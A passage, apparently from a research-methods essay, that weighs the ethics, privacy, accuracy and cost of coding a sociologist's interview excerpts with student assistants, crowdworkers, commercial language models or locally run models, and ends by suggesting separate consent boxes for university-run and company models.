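| Exploitation | Possible if students can't refuse | Depends on pay and unpaid time | Possible in the supply chain, which her payment supports | Possible in past work, which she doesn't fund |

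Using the student assistants raises the fewest problems, provided the sociologist pays them for every hour and lets them skip distressing interviews. They may find it hard to complain if she also marks their essays, so someone else should handle complaints. Crowdworkers cost more here and offer less privacy, and they may use a chatbot themselves. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model for a summarising task. So she could pay for human work and still have her interviewees' words end up with an AI company.

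If the researcher uses the commercial model, the effect on her interviewees matters more than her small payment to the developer. Someone who described hiding debts from a husband for a study may not have expected a company to receive the transcript. According to the Commission's guidelines, researchers should not give other people's personal data to outside AI systems without consent, although the law may allow other grounds. Removing names may not be enough to protect the interviewees. A contract that forbids training on the interviews would reduce the risk, but it would not replace the interviewees' agreement.

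Running a model locally to code interviews keeps them private, but the model may be less accurate. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) reports a user study of this approach. Models are often called "open" because anyone can download them, even if the developer has not disclosed the training data. A model trained on openly licensed text, such as one built from the Common Pile, would largely address the objection that training data is stolen, if it could code the interviews well enough.

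She also needs to know whether the model's mistakes distort her results. If it agrees with the students on 90% of the 1,000 test excerpts, it would label about 1,000 of the 10,000 differently than they would. Rare themes are harder to check. If only 2% of excerpts mention violence, a model that never marks violence is right 98% of the time but useless for studying it. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) examines having several models discuss their disagreements. This may catch some errors, but models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes.

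Julian Ashwin and colleagues found a related problem in 2023 when they used language models to code interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler models trained on careful human annotations had less bias. Newer language models may do better, but the sociologist should still compare errors between groups, such as men and women. A simple program that learns from her students' coding by counting words would also avoid the dispute over scraped data.

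She may not need to code everything. If she only wants to know how common each theme is, a random sample of 2,000 excerpts would usually give an answer within about two percentage points, or somewhat more because excerpts from the same person are alike. Students could code the sample in 50 hours for $1,000. If she wants to do reflexive analysis, she should read the interviews herself. At the students' pace, all 10,000 excerpts would take her about six weeks full-time, and probably longer if she thinks hard about them.

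If she needs every excerpt, for instance to compare small groups, the best choice is probably a local model with paid students checking its output. This would cost about $4,500 less than having students do everything. The students would lose that income, but she could use the savings to pay some of them for other work on the project, or to give each of the 400 interviewees about $11. A commercial model would be easier to justify if it made far fewer mistakes than the local one and the interviewees had agreed to its use. The consent form for her next study could have one box for agreeing to a model run at the university and another for a company's model.
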